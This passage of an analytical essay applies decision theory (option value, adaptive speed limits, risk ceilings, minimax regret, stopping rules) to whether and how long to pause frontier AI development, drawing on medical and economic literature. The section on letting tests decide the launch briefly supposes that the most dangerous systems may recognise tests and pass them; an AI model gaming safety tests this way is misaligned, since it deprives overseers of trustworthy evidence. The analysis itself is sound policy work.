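Health services face a similar problem when a new treatment looks promising but might be harmful. *The Option Value of Delay in Health Technology Assessment* (Eckermann and Willan, 2008) compares three choices: adopt the treatment without a trial, delay adoption until a trial is finished, or adopt it while running a trial. If adoption is irreversible, delaying is better than adopting without a trial when the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is larger than the cost of getting the information. That cost includes the harm to patients who would have benefited from the treatment during the delay.

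For example, suppose a treatment has a 70 percent chance of giving every patient an extra year of healthy life and a 30 percent chance of costing every patient a year. A thousand people a year will need it for the next ten years. Adopting it now has an expected gain of 4,000 years. A two-year trial that settles the question leaves 8,000 patients who can benefit from the answer, for an expected gain of 5,600 years. A five-year trial leaves only 5,000 patients and an expected gain of 3,500, so it would be better to adopt the treatment at once. (This ignores what the trial costs and any effect on the people in it.)

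According to *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008), earlier calculations overstated the value of trials. The calculations excluded trial participants from the patients who could benefit, but did not exclude patients treated elsewhere while the trial was running.

The value of information also depends on how long people will use it. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* considers a possible trial of a programme to reduce drinking among people with HIV in East Africa. Perfect information about the programme could be worth up to $14.8 million if the programme ran for 20 years, but at the prices recommended for the region it would be worth nothing if the programme ran for only five or ten. Evidence about AI models may be useful for even less time, because companies replace the models so often. A five-year study of one model's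 flaws would be of little use for decisions about later models unless those models had the same flaws.

If doctors can stop using the treatment later, the best choice in the invented example is to adopt it and run the two-year trial at the same time, with an expected gain of 6,400 years. Eckermann and Willan show that this choice is less attractive when reversing it is expensive. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* gives the example of a treatment with high initial costs that only later health benefits make up for, so stopping early wastes the initial spending.

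Companies already learn about AI models by releasing them and studying them in use. This is reasonable while they can withdraw a model that turns out badly. They might not be able to withdraw a superintelligence, so they would have to either launch it untested or hold it back for a trial. It is hard to know when releases have become irreversible.

### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should develop a natural area that it could never restore. They showed that if people expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, they should be more reluctant to develop now, even if they don't mind risk, because they can still develop the area later if they preserve it.

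Option value is the extra value a choice has because it keeps later choices open. In the example, it is the difference in value between delaying with the freedom not to build and delaying with a commitment to build regardless. That difference is 6.30 points, which is the 35 percent chance of the infeasible case multiplied by the 18 points saved by not building. It is the same whether the delay loses few points or many.

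Delay can also close options, so wanting to keep them open isn't always a reason to wait. People may die while they wait, a country may use up its lead, and a pause may become permanent. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours delay only if building closes off more value than waiting does. If unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, building closes off far more, but a small chance of that has to be weighed against a larger chance of losing a lead.

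### Does waiting teach us anything?

In *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1993), the economist Robert Pindyck distinguished two reasons why a company might not know what a project will cost. First, it may not know what materials and labour will cost or how regulations will change. These things become clearer over time whether or not the company starts work, so it has a reason to wait. Second, it may not know how difficult the project is. Pindyck called this technical uncertainty, and it gives the company a reason to start, because it can find out how difficult the project is only by doing the work.

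Suppose a project will earn 100 if the company completes it. The first stage costs 10, and only completing that stage will reveal whether the rest will cost 20 or 200, which are equally likely. Starting is worth 30 on average, because the company can give up if the rest will cost 200. It spends 10 for a 50 percent chance of making a profit of 80 on the remaining work. If it had to commit to the whole project at the start, the expected cost would be 120, and it would lose 20 on average.

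Uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment is mostly technical. If governments paused AI and nobody did any research, they would know little more about that difficulty after ten years than they do today. They would learn more just by waiting about other things that matter to the decision, such as whether China will accept inspections or whether medicine can slow ageing without superintelligence.

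Pindyck's reasoning is a good argument for funding alignment research even if the research will probably fail, because early work can show whether to continue. It is a weaker argument for delay, since researchers can start without one and need it only if their work would otherwise take too long to affect the decision to build.

If some failures appear only in systems more capable than today's, then governments, unlike a company building a power station, can learn about them only by taking the risk they want to avoid.

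### Speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study this conflict in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company can scale up a technology but never scale it back. People learn about its dangers by scaling it up ("learning by doing") and by letting time pass ("learning by waiting"). Scaling up risks making a dangerous technology permanent, while waiting postpones the benefits of a safe one. Discovering some dangers may require both, such as a side effect that appears only after years of large-scale use.

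A regulator may know less about a technology than the company it wants to control. The regulator also doesn't know exactly what the company wants, only that it is more willing to gamble than society is. That could be because the company gets an outsized share of the gains, or because other people bear much of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result across everything the company might know and however much it might like to gamble.

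The best policy is an adaptive speed limit. Using only what it knows, the regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, and makes that the legal maximum. It revises the limit as evidence comes in. The company can go slower without penalty, but it can't go faster.

In the proof, the worst case is a company that knows nothing the regulator doesn't, and then no policy can do better than the regulator's own choice of speed. If the company knows more and goes slower than the limit, it must have a reason, such as bad news or the expectation of learning something soon. A company more willing to gamble than society is would go slower only when that is good for society too, so its private knowledge can only improve on the worst case.

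Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy that both offers this guarantee and is one the regulator would always be willing to carry through. A regulator that announced a fixed ten-year ban might want to lift it if good news arrived after three years, and companies could plan on the ban ending early. An adaptive limit would avoid this problem because it already allows for good news.

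In an extension of the model, researchers can also use the time to make a dangerous technology safe, which may be harder once it has been scaled up. The adaptive speed limit is still the best policy. If the regulator thinks any further scaling could be catastrophic, the limit could stay at the present level for years, which amounts to a pause.

The model has only one company. In a race, a company might scale up as fast as the law allows despite bad news, for fear that a rival would do so anyway. The argument that a company's caution benefits everyone still holds, but companies would be cautious less often, and the limit wouldn't bind foreign rivals. The regulator must also be able to measure how far the technology has been scaled up, which is hard if a company uses its best models internally before anyone else sees them.

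The theorems don't determine how strict the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, in hindsight, the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because people learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm. They also think AI may still be some way from needing any limit. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Under their approach, such evidence should lead a regulator to reconsider the limit.

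### Letting tests decide the launch

In most of Bostrom's timing models, developers choose a launch date in advance. In one version, they instead choose a policy for whether to launch or keep working after each new piece of evidence.

When the system is ready, nobody knows how dangerous it is. The chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, for an average of 50 percent. Safety work then reduces the risk, whatever its starting level. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

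By the time of the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. A pass lowers the developers' estimate to 24 percent, and a fail raises it to 64 percent. If the system also passes the next test, the estimate falls to 13 percent.

Under the best policy, the system usually launches within a year or two unless it was very dangerous at the start. If it repeatedly fails tests, the wait is longer. A fixed delay is the same length whether the system passes every test or fails them all. Testing sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes makes it safer. The benefit looks small in percentage terms, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent tests that can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

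The model assumes that more dangerous systems fail tests more often and that each test gives fresh evidence. If all the tests share a blind spot, developers learn nothing new from a second pass. The estimate would then fall only because of the extra safety work, to 19 percent instead of 13. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at recognising tests, a pass could even be evidence of greater danger.

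Bostrom's developers can launch a system or wait, but they never abandon it. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes an older model in which companies considering a new technology can also reject it. A company adopts the technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below a lower one, and pays for more information if the benefit is in between. An AI policy with only an upper threshold would specify when a system is safe enough to launch, but not when to abandon it.

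Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. If a company would launch on the same day whatever the tests found, the tests would not make that launch safer, though the company might still learn something useful for its next model.

### Buying the ability to pause

A government that can't stop AI development has the same problem. In the version of the example with an expensive delay, it ends up with 40 however much it learns, because it can't act on the information. A government that can pause but learns nothing before or during the delay also ends up with 40, since building now is its best choice. A government with both the ability to pause and an infallible adviser gets 62, which is 22 more than it would get with only one of them or neither.

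It can make sense to build the capacity to pause AI before deciding whether to use it. Building that capacity is like buying a financial option, which is a right to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. The buyer pays a small amount now and may never use the option. Similarly, someone can favour preparing for a pause while believing that one will probably be unnecessary.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, takes roughly this position in a report responding to the July open letter. It recommends 23 preparatory measures but doesn't recommend slowing AI down now. The measures include better information about how far companies have automated AI research, a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what it is doing, and at least $84 million a year, or about 25 cents per American, for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. IFP wants the measures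 to be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appear, and it warns that unprepared politicians might respond to a crisis crudely, for example by banning new data centres.

The government would also set thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move people and computing power towards safety research or new uses for existing AI. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Its plan might therefore be enough if alignment needs only a little more time and attention, but not if it needs ten years.

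MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a much stronger option called an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional machinery to halt dangerous AI development worldwide on demand. MIRI expects the world to need it, but argues that people who disagree should still want humanity to be able to stop if it decides to. MIRI also argues that the same machinery would help against terrorism and other threats.

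Either option loses value if the warning doesn't come in time. Suppose a clear warning comes before building in only half of the cases where building now would be catastrophic, and the government builds without one. The combined value of the warning and the ability to pause then falls from 22 to 11. MIRI doesn't expect weaker systems to give a clear warning, so it has less reason than IFP to wait for one before using the option.

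The option also has drawbacks besides its price. Companies might take more risks if they believed someone else could always stop them in time. A system able to halt AI everywhere would also give a lot of power to whoever controlled it. One of IFP's criteria is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse. MIRI rates the danger of locking in a harmful regime as medium even in its preferred scenario, where it rates the dangers of war, misuse and loss of control as low. If the inspectors could also spy on ordinary users, or if one government could switch off its rivals' AI but keep its own, many countries would have good reason to refuse the option however little it cost.

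## Promises that must hold however hard alignment is

Calculating expected value requires a probability for each of the three cases, and people disagree enormously about those probabilities. A government could instead look for a plan with an acceptable outcome in every case it can't rule out. It would no longer have to settle the probabilities, but it would have to decide which outcomes are acceptable and which cases it can rule out.

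### Choosing without probabilities

Take the earlier invented example with the expensive delay, and suppose the government must commit today to one of three plans.

| Plan | Easy | Delay-dependent | Infeasible | Worst outcome | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Delay, then build | 60 | 60 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Never build | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Each plan beats every other plan in at least one case, so the government can't rule any out without weighing the cases against each other. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes three rules for making such a choice.

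- **Expected value** favours building now, which is worth 40 with the earlier probabilities, against 39.7 for delay and 20 for never building.
- **Maximin** picks the plan with the best worst outcome. That is never building, because its value can't fall below 20.
- **Minimax regret** picks the plan with the smallest worst regret. Regret is the gap between what a plan achieves in a given case and what the best available plan would have achieved in that case. A government that delays when alignment is easy gets 60 instead of 100, so its regret is 40. The other two plans can do worse than that, so this rule favours delay.

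Three reasonable rules therefore pick three different plans from the same table.

The statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951, in a passage that appears in lecture slides from cemmap, a British econometrics centre. He objected that it can lead people to act as if they knew nothing, however much relevant evidence they collect. He didn't think minimax regret had the same fault. In the table, minimax regret rules out never building because that plan would lose 80 points if alignment were easy.

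### What a government could require

Of the AI Futures Project's four options for pacing American companies, a pause is the simplest to enforce, because a government could make companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so anyone who disguised capability research as safety research would be giving it to their competitors. Alternatively, companies could limit the models they use to help with AI research to those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

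The group thinks it would be ideal to cap the risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk each company poses, and the government would keep it below, say, 1 percent a month. Companies could then go faster when they had good evidence of safety. Fixed shares of computing power slow AI down mostly at low levels of capability, whereas the group most wants extra time later.

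It acknowledges that 1 percent a month is very high. American aviation regulators allow at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group also worries that companies would pressure the assessors, or that a government might use their subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

A cap on risk doesn't limit how long companies have to wait. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a government might also want to promise that no delay will exceed a year.

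### A model of the two promises

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) asks when a government can make both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. The model covers the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. Companies use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and their total computing power doubles every six months.

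Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against every later model:

hazard = (danger of operating the model + danger of advancing × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

Gan compares this to climbing a mountain. Every day at altitude is dangerous, and so is every stretch of the climb. A slower climber covers the same stretches but spends more days at altitude, so going slowly helps only if the climber uses the time to adapt. For AI, adapting means learning how to make it safer. The hazard halves each time S rises by ln 2.

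The risk ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe each month. The deadline lets each level of capability arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. It applies throughout the takeoff period because a rival could overtake at any point.

Safety productivity determines how fast S grows. Gan works out a value for it from the AI Futures Project's judgements and calls this the fitted productivity. A promise counts as a guarantee only if it would hold at every productivity the government can't rule out.

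### How much the research has to achieve

With no safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. That hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times.

Learning is fastest when all computing power goes to safety research. This is 20 times the usual share, but it makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns to it. At the fitted productivity, each halving then takes 2.9 months, and all 5.8 halvings take 17.2 months (5.8 and 2.9 are rounded).

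The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months of delay. If research is less productive, the minimum time rises in proportion.

| Productivity compared with the fitted value | Minimum months of research |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 |
| 0.57 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 172 |
| 0 | Never enough |

If a government can't rule out a productivity below about 0.57, no policy can guarantee both promises. Pausing at a different time or doing the research in a different order doesn't help, because the companies still need the same amount of knowledge.

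The last row matters most for anyone who thinks alignment might be infeasible. If productivity could be arbitrarily low, the minimum time has no upper limit, so the government can't guarantee both a deadline and a fixed ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard. It could keep the risk low by never allowing the final model, but then it would break its promise about delay. This conclusion doesn't depend on Gan's numbers.

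### Learn first, then build

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that would work and proposes one called learn-then-replay.

For the first 12 months, companies stop capability research and put all their computing power into safety. They then develop AI along the same path they would have followed at full speed, but one year later. By then they have four times as much computing power, so the capability research that would have taken 50 percent of their computing power a year earlier takes only 12.5 percent. The other 87.5 percent goes to safety research until the takeoff period ends.

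This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. It needs more than 0.57 mainly because advancing at full speed adds as much hazard as operating the model, so research has to halve the hazard once more. Nobody knows whether some other policy could keep both promises between 0.57 and 0.69.

Learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69. At the fitted productivity, it leaves a 2 percent chance, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

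Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would otherwise get over five years, and they would get nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is only 13 percent because computing power keeps growing, so most of the value comes near the end. The model leaves out revenue, so it doesn't show how companies would pay their bills in the meantime.

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would greatly reduce the loss from keeping these promises. If the government could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, companies could learn for only 7.5 months and keep serving some customers afterwards. The five-year loss would then be 4.1 percent, although customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years. The chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent at the fitted productivity, because this policy has no safety margin.

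The ceiling alone does little to limit the total risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. Learn-then-replay does much better because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of that time. A government that wants to limit the total risk should cap that total as well as the risk in each month.

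### Where the numbers come from

Like Gan's model of agreements between countries, this one relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements. The group gave its figures of 18 months, three companies and a fall in risk from 75 to about 40 percent "for the sake of example", and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is.

Gan gets the fitted productivity by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. During this pause, companies would do their usual amount of safety research and their computing power would stay constant. For the risk to fall that far, each month of research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

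This probably overstates how productive research is, because the 40 percent also reflects rules about how companies use the time. If those rules account for much of the improvement, research is less productive than Gan assumes. At half the fitted productivity, the government can't keep both promises.

Many people think the risk at full speed is well below 75 percent. Gan repeats the calculation with 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the required productivities are still 0.57 and 0.69, because the ceiling falls along with the risk. At 5 percent, the ceiling is 0.18 percent a month. The original ceiling would be easier to stay under if AI were less dangerous, but it would also be a much weaker promise.

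A slower takeoff helps a little. If it lasts 36 months instead of 18, the required productivities fall to 0.50 and 0.59. But under learn-then-replay, customers would then lose 43 percent of five-year services, because they get nothing for four years.

### If early lessons don't carry over

Learn-then-replay depends on knowledge gained from today's models still protecting people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless over the takeoff period, the policy needs safety research to have a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69. It would then fail even at Gan's fitted value for productivity. Another policy might still succeed, since the lowest productivity at which any policy can succeed in this version is 0.49.

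Poor transfer is also a reason to pause later, but in the model, delaying the pause reduces the risk surprisingly little. Gan considers a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety. If knowledge keeps its full value, the pause should start immediately, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If half the knowledge is lost and research also becomes three times as productive on the strongest models, the best time to start is a little after nine months. The risk is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

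Bostrom's advice to pause late could therefore be right even though a late pause gains little over an early one. With a late pause, the hazard can also exceed the promised ceiling before the pause starts. If half the knowledge is lost and later research is more productive, no start date keeps the hazard below the original ceiling. If the ceiling is about three times higher, a government has a window of about ten weeks, between 13.5 and 15.8 months into the takeoff period, in which to start the pause. If the pause starts earlier, companies won't learn enough to protect against the final models, and if it starts later, the hazard will already have passed the ceiling.

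### When slowing down makes things worse

A risk ceiling fixes the level of danger and lets the delay vary, but a rule can instead fix how computing power is used and let the danger vary. Suppose research is only a quarter as productive as the fitted value, but the risk at full speed is still 75 percent. A company that slows down just enough to stay below the ceiling is then delayed by 52 months, and the total risk rises to 95 percent because it operates dangerous models for years. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would instead lower the risk by about 15 percentage points and keep the delay to 12 months.

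If research achieves nothing, even those minimum shares raise the risk by about 5 points. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it by almost 5 points. The early models aren't very dangerous, and companies have more computing power when they resume, so they spend less time operating the most dangerous ones.

This is the opposite of the usual worry that a pause will lead to a dangerous rush afterwards. It depends on Gan's doubtful assumptions that advancing twice as fast doesn't make each step more dangerous and that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts. Rushing through the takeoff period looks much less attractive if the systems at the end of it are still misaligned.

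### Choosing the smallest worst regret

A government that can't guarantee a level of safety could still try to choose a rule it won't regret much. Gan (2026) tests this in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* with 13 possible versions of how safety research works. The versions differ in how productive the research is, how well knowledge transfers to stronger models, whether safety work also makes AI more capable, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period.

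The government must fix the shares of computing power before learning which version is true. In the main comparison, customers can lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would get during the takeoff period, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late. For each version, Gan calculates the lowest risk the government could have achieved within those limits if it had known that version was true. Regret is how far the actual risk exceeds that minimum, in percentage points.

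If customers can use the computing power that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff period, the best rule gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers.

| How safety research works | Risk at full speed | Risk under the rule | Regret in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted productivity | 75% | 58% | 0 |
| A quarter of the fitted productivity | 98% | 97% | 0 |
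| Half the knowledge lost | 87% | 77% | 0 |
| Danger continues afterwards | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0 |
| Safety work also advances capability | 75% | 59% | 5.4 |

In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, regret is at most 0.28 points at every budget Gan tries. The government hardly needs to know how productive safety research is, because the best division of computing power barely depends on it.

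A government can have small regret while people are still in danger. In the fourth row, its regret is zero because a 99.25 percent chance of catastrophe is the best it could have achieved with its budget.

The largest regret, 5.9 points, comes from a version in which safety work also advances capability. AI then reaches the final level sooner and customers lose less, so the government could have afforded more safety research. Finding out whether safety work has this effect would reduce the worst regret to zero, but finding out whether productivity is low wouldn't reduce it.

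This is consistent with the earlier result, where almost everything depended on productivity, because here the government has already decided how much service and time to give up. Productivity hardly affects how it should use that sacrifice, but greatly affects whether the sacrifice is worth making. The same sacrifice reduces the risk by 17 points at the fitted productivity and by about 1 point at a quarter of that productivity.

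### Should the least likely case decide?

The main objection to worst-case rules is that they ignore how likely the worst case is. In the table of three plans, even if the easy case were 99 percent likely, minimax regret would still select the expensive delay and maximin would still select never building.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show that very few scenarios can determine the whole decision. If a government sets two quantities, such as the minimum shares for customers and safety, at most three scenarios may matter. Planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore rely on an arbitrary choice of scenarios instead.

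The government can't make both of Gan's guarantees, the ceiling and the deadline, if one adviser persuades it that a productivity of 0.5 is possible, even if that adviser thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000. Ruling out some productivities means deciding which small probabilities to ignore, and so does setting a futility threshold. The government could at least be open about this by promising, for example, that the ceiling and the deadline will hold unless productivity is below a level it considers 95 percent likely to be exceeded.

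Anderson and Zachary also give reasons to use minimax regret. When a scenario is terrible whatever anyone does, no plan has much regret in it, so the scenario has little influence on the choice. In the example, the infeasible case determines the choice under maximin but not under minimax regret. They add that some questions, such as how many British homes will use hydrogen for heating in 2040, offer no reasonable basis for probabilities. In such cases, a clear procedure can protect public officials from suspicions of favouritism.

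*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) adds that a plan with a small worst regret is close to the best available plan in every case. People who disagree about the probabilities can then agree on the plan. This argument is strong when the worst regret is 0.28 points, but not when it is 40 points out of 100, as it is for the expensive delay.

A stranger problem with minimax regret is that adding an option the government rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose a company proposes a crash programme to build superintelligence even faster. It would be worth 125 in the easy case and −10 in the other two, where the catastrophe would come sooner. Adding this option raises the regret of delaying in the easy case to 65, because the government could have had 125 instead of 60. Building now still has a worst regret of 60, and the crash programme has a worst regret of 70. The government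 therefore rejects the crash programme but switches from delaying to building now.

Anderson and Zachary warn that companies competing for public projects could exploit this. *Econometrics For Decision Making* doesn't consider that sufficient reason to reject minimax regret. But it is a serious problem for AI policy if the companies that want to build AI also help list the options.

A compromise is to use a range of probabilities and choose the plan with the smallest expected regret at the worst point in that range. Without the crash programme, suppose the infeasible case has a probability of 35 percent and the easy case has a probability between 30 and 50 percent. The largest expected regret is then 28 for building now and 26.3 for the expensive delay, so delay is slightly better. If new evidence raises the range for the easy case to between 40 and 60 percent, the figures become 22 and 30.3,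 and building now is better. Ordinary minimax regret would recommend delay both times because it cannot take the new evidence into account.

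## When to stop: learning from failure and giving up

A government that promises to end a delay by a certain date still has to decide what to do if researchers haven't solved alignment by then. It may also want to end the delay sooner if the research is making no progress. For both decisions it needs a stopping rule, which fixes in advance what evidence or date ends an attempt. Choosing a good rule requires knowing how likely success still is after a given amount of failure.

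### How quickly should hope fade?

Suppose a problem has a probability p of being solvable. If it is solvable, researchers solve it at a constant rate of λ per year, and otherwise they never do. After t years without success, either the problem is solvable and the researchers have been unlucky, which had a probability of p × e^(−λt) at the start, or it is unsolvable, which had a probability of 1 − p. To get the current probability that it is solvable, divide the probability of bad luck by the sum of the two:

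p(t) = p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

In an invented example, a problem has a 50 percent chance of being solvable. If it is solvable, the success rate is 0.2 a year, so a solution would take five years on average. The chance that the problem is solvable falls to 27 percent after five years of failure and to 12 percent after ten.

Suppose a solution is worth 100 and each year of trying costs 2. If the problem is solvable, another year of work brings an expected gain of about 0.2 × 100 = 20. Multiplied by the chance that the problem is solvable, this gain exceeds the cost as long as that chance is above 10 percent. Researchers should therefore stop when the chance falls to 10 percent, after about 11 years.

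| Stop after | Chance of solving the problem | Expected cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 32% | 8.2 | 23.4 |
| 11 years | 44% | 15.4 | 29.0 |
| 20 years | 49% | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| 30 years | 50% | 35.0 | 14.9 |

Stopping after five years is about as bad as stopping after 20. But the exact date matters little, since stopping three years too early or four years too late loses only about one point.

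If research is slower, failure is weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable. With a success rate of 0.05 a year, the problem would still have a 38 percent chance of being solvable after ten years of failure. Yet researchers should stop sooner, after about eight years, when that chance is still 40 percent, because each further year is so unlikely to bring a solution.

This result is consistent with the earlier model of unknown difficulty, in which the chance that the next doubling of work would succeed rose as failures continued. Each doubling took twice as long as the last, so the chance of success in any one year still fell.

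### Is it the problem or the approach?

The formula treats research as one long attempt. In practice, researchers try an approach, drop it and try another, and they can't tell from a failure whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), the economist Nicholas Wu works out what researchers should do given this uncertainty.

In his model, a solver divides their effort among approaches and can pay a fixed cost to come up with a new one. Some approaches are valid and the rest never work. A valid approach succeeds quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard. A solver who knows how hard the problem is should give each approach the same amount of time, then drop it for good if it hasn't worked.

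When solvers don't know how hard a problem is, the best strategy includes returning to earlier approaches. In Wu's worked example, each approach has a 75 percent chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes an average of six months if the problem is easy and a year if it is hard. The solver should spend 1.06 years on the first approach and the same on the second, then work on both until 2.25 years have passed before paying for a third.

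On these numbers, when the solver drops the first approach, it has a 41 percent chance of being valid, and the problem has a 60 percent chance of being hard. As the second approach also fails, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69 percent. The first approach's failure is then weaker evidence against it, so its chance of being valid rises to 43 percent even though nobody has worked on it since. A third approach becomes less attractive because it would probably be slow too and devising it takes resources, so it is better to give the first two a little longer.

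Similarly, if today's alignment methods fail, that would be a reason to look again at the theoretical work that researchers focused on before 2020.

If a "hard" problem is one that is slow to solve, the solver never stops looking for new approaches. After enough failure, they conclude that all their approaches were flawed, and work on a flawed approach gives no information about how hard the problem is. Their estimate of its difficulty gradually returns to where it started, so a new approach looks worth paying for again. If a "hard" problem is one that is impossible to solve, they should try only a limited number of approaches, though they keep working on the old ones because the model treats effort as free. A government also has to weigh the yearly cost of delay.

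Wu shows that if "hard" means impossible, then among people who have failed for the same length of time, those who have tried more approaches should be more pessimistic. Suppose a problem has a 50 percent chance of being impossible. If it is possible, each approach has a 1 in 4 chance of being valid, and a valid approach takes a year on average to succeed. After ten years of failure on one approach, the chance that the problem is impossible is 57 percent. After one year of failure on each of ten approaches, it is 85 percent.

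So a failed delay would be much stronger evidence that alignment is infeasible if researchers had used it to try many different approaches. But they might not do that on their own. Wu also considers an investor who funds an entrepreneur to solve a problem. The entrepreneur bears the cost of coming up with new ideas but gets only part of the reward, so they stick with each idea for too long.

### When to stop a drug trial

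Statisticians have turned this kind of reasoning into rules for drug trials. Partway through a large trial, an independent board may review the results and recommend stopping if the drug is unlikely to prove effective. A common measure is conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a statistically significant benefit, given the results so far and an assumption about the results from the remaining patients. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives 10 to 20 percent as typical thresholds below which stopping is considered.

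Conditional power depends heavily on what is assumed about the remaining patients. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with disappointing results at the halfway point. Its conditional power is 36 percent if the drug works as well in the remaining patients as the investigators originally hoped, but about 1 percent if the current trend continues.

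They recommend relying mainly on the original hypothesis, because early trends are unreliable. Suppose a trial is designed to have a 10 percent chance of missing an effective drug, and the board stops it if the estimated chance of success falls below 20 percent. If the board bases that estimate on the current trend and checks six times, the chance of missing an effective drug rises to 31 percent. If it uses the original hypothesis, the chance is at most 12.5 percent, however often it checks.

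The lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 shows how a decision to stop early can go wrong. In March 2011, with almost half the planned data, conditional power (the chance of a significant final result) was 10 percent if the current trend continued, and the board recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. When investigators analysed the data 16 months later, they found a significant benefit. Patients who took the drug got worse or died at 83 percent of the rate of those who didn't. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power at the time of the decision would have been 62 percent under the original hypothesis.

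The benefit was only just significant, and the final analysis used central reviewers' assessments of the patients, whereas the board had relied on the investigators' assessments. So the case doesn't prove that the board made a bad decision given the data it had. Other trials stop at a sensible point. A trial of intensive blood-sugar control after strokes ended after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients, when 20.5 percent of the treated group and 21.6 percent of the comparison group had done well.

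Another method requires no assumption about how well the drug works. The board calculates how often a trial that would end up just barely succeeding would look this bad by now, and stops the trial if the answer is 2.5 percent or less. With six checks, the chance of missing an effective drug rises only from 10 percent to 11.2 percent.

Ciolino and colleagues advise trial designers to set such rules in advance but generally not to make them binding, because the board may know something the rules leave out.

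### Agreeing to stop before starting

In intensive care, doctors and families can agree on a time-limited trial of life support. When the time is up, they continue it if the patient has responded and withdraw it if not. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* (2026) recommends settling the goals, dates and criteria for reassessment before treatment begins. For cancer patients, *When and for Whom Does Intensive Care Unit Admission Change the Prognosis* suggests trials of 1 to 4 days for many solid tumours with a poor outlook, and up to 8 to 12 days for blood cancers or less severe acute illness.

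Time-limited trials are useful because doctors often can't tell at admission how a patient will respond. *Admission to intensive care* (2026) explains that predictions become more stable once doctors have watched the response long enough. The family also gets time to understand the illness and work out what the patient would want.

But an agreement to stop is easy to break. *Ethical boundary decisions in intensive care medicine* (2024) warns that if people don't keep to the agreed goals, treatment drags on unnecessarily and becomes harder to change later. Time-limited trials also seem to be uncommon, or at least rarely written down. *Characterizing the Documentation of Time-Limited Trials in Goals of Care Notes* (2025) found them mentioned in only 69 of 5,475 notes from 21 hospitals about seriously ill patients' goals.

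### The tiger nobody has seen

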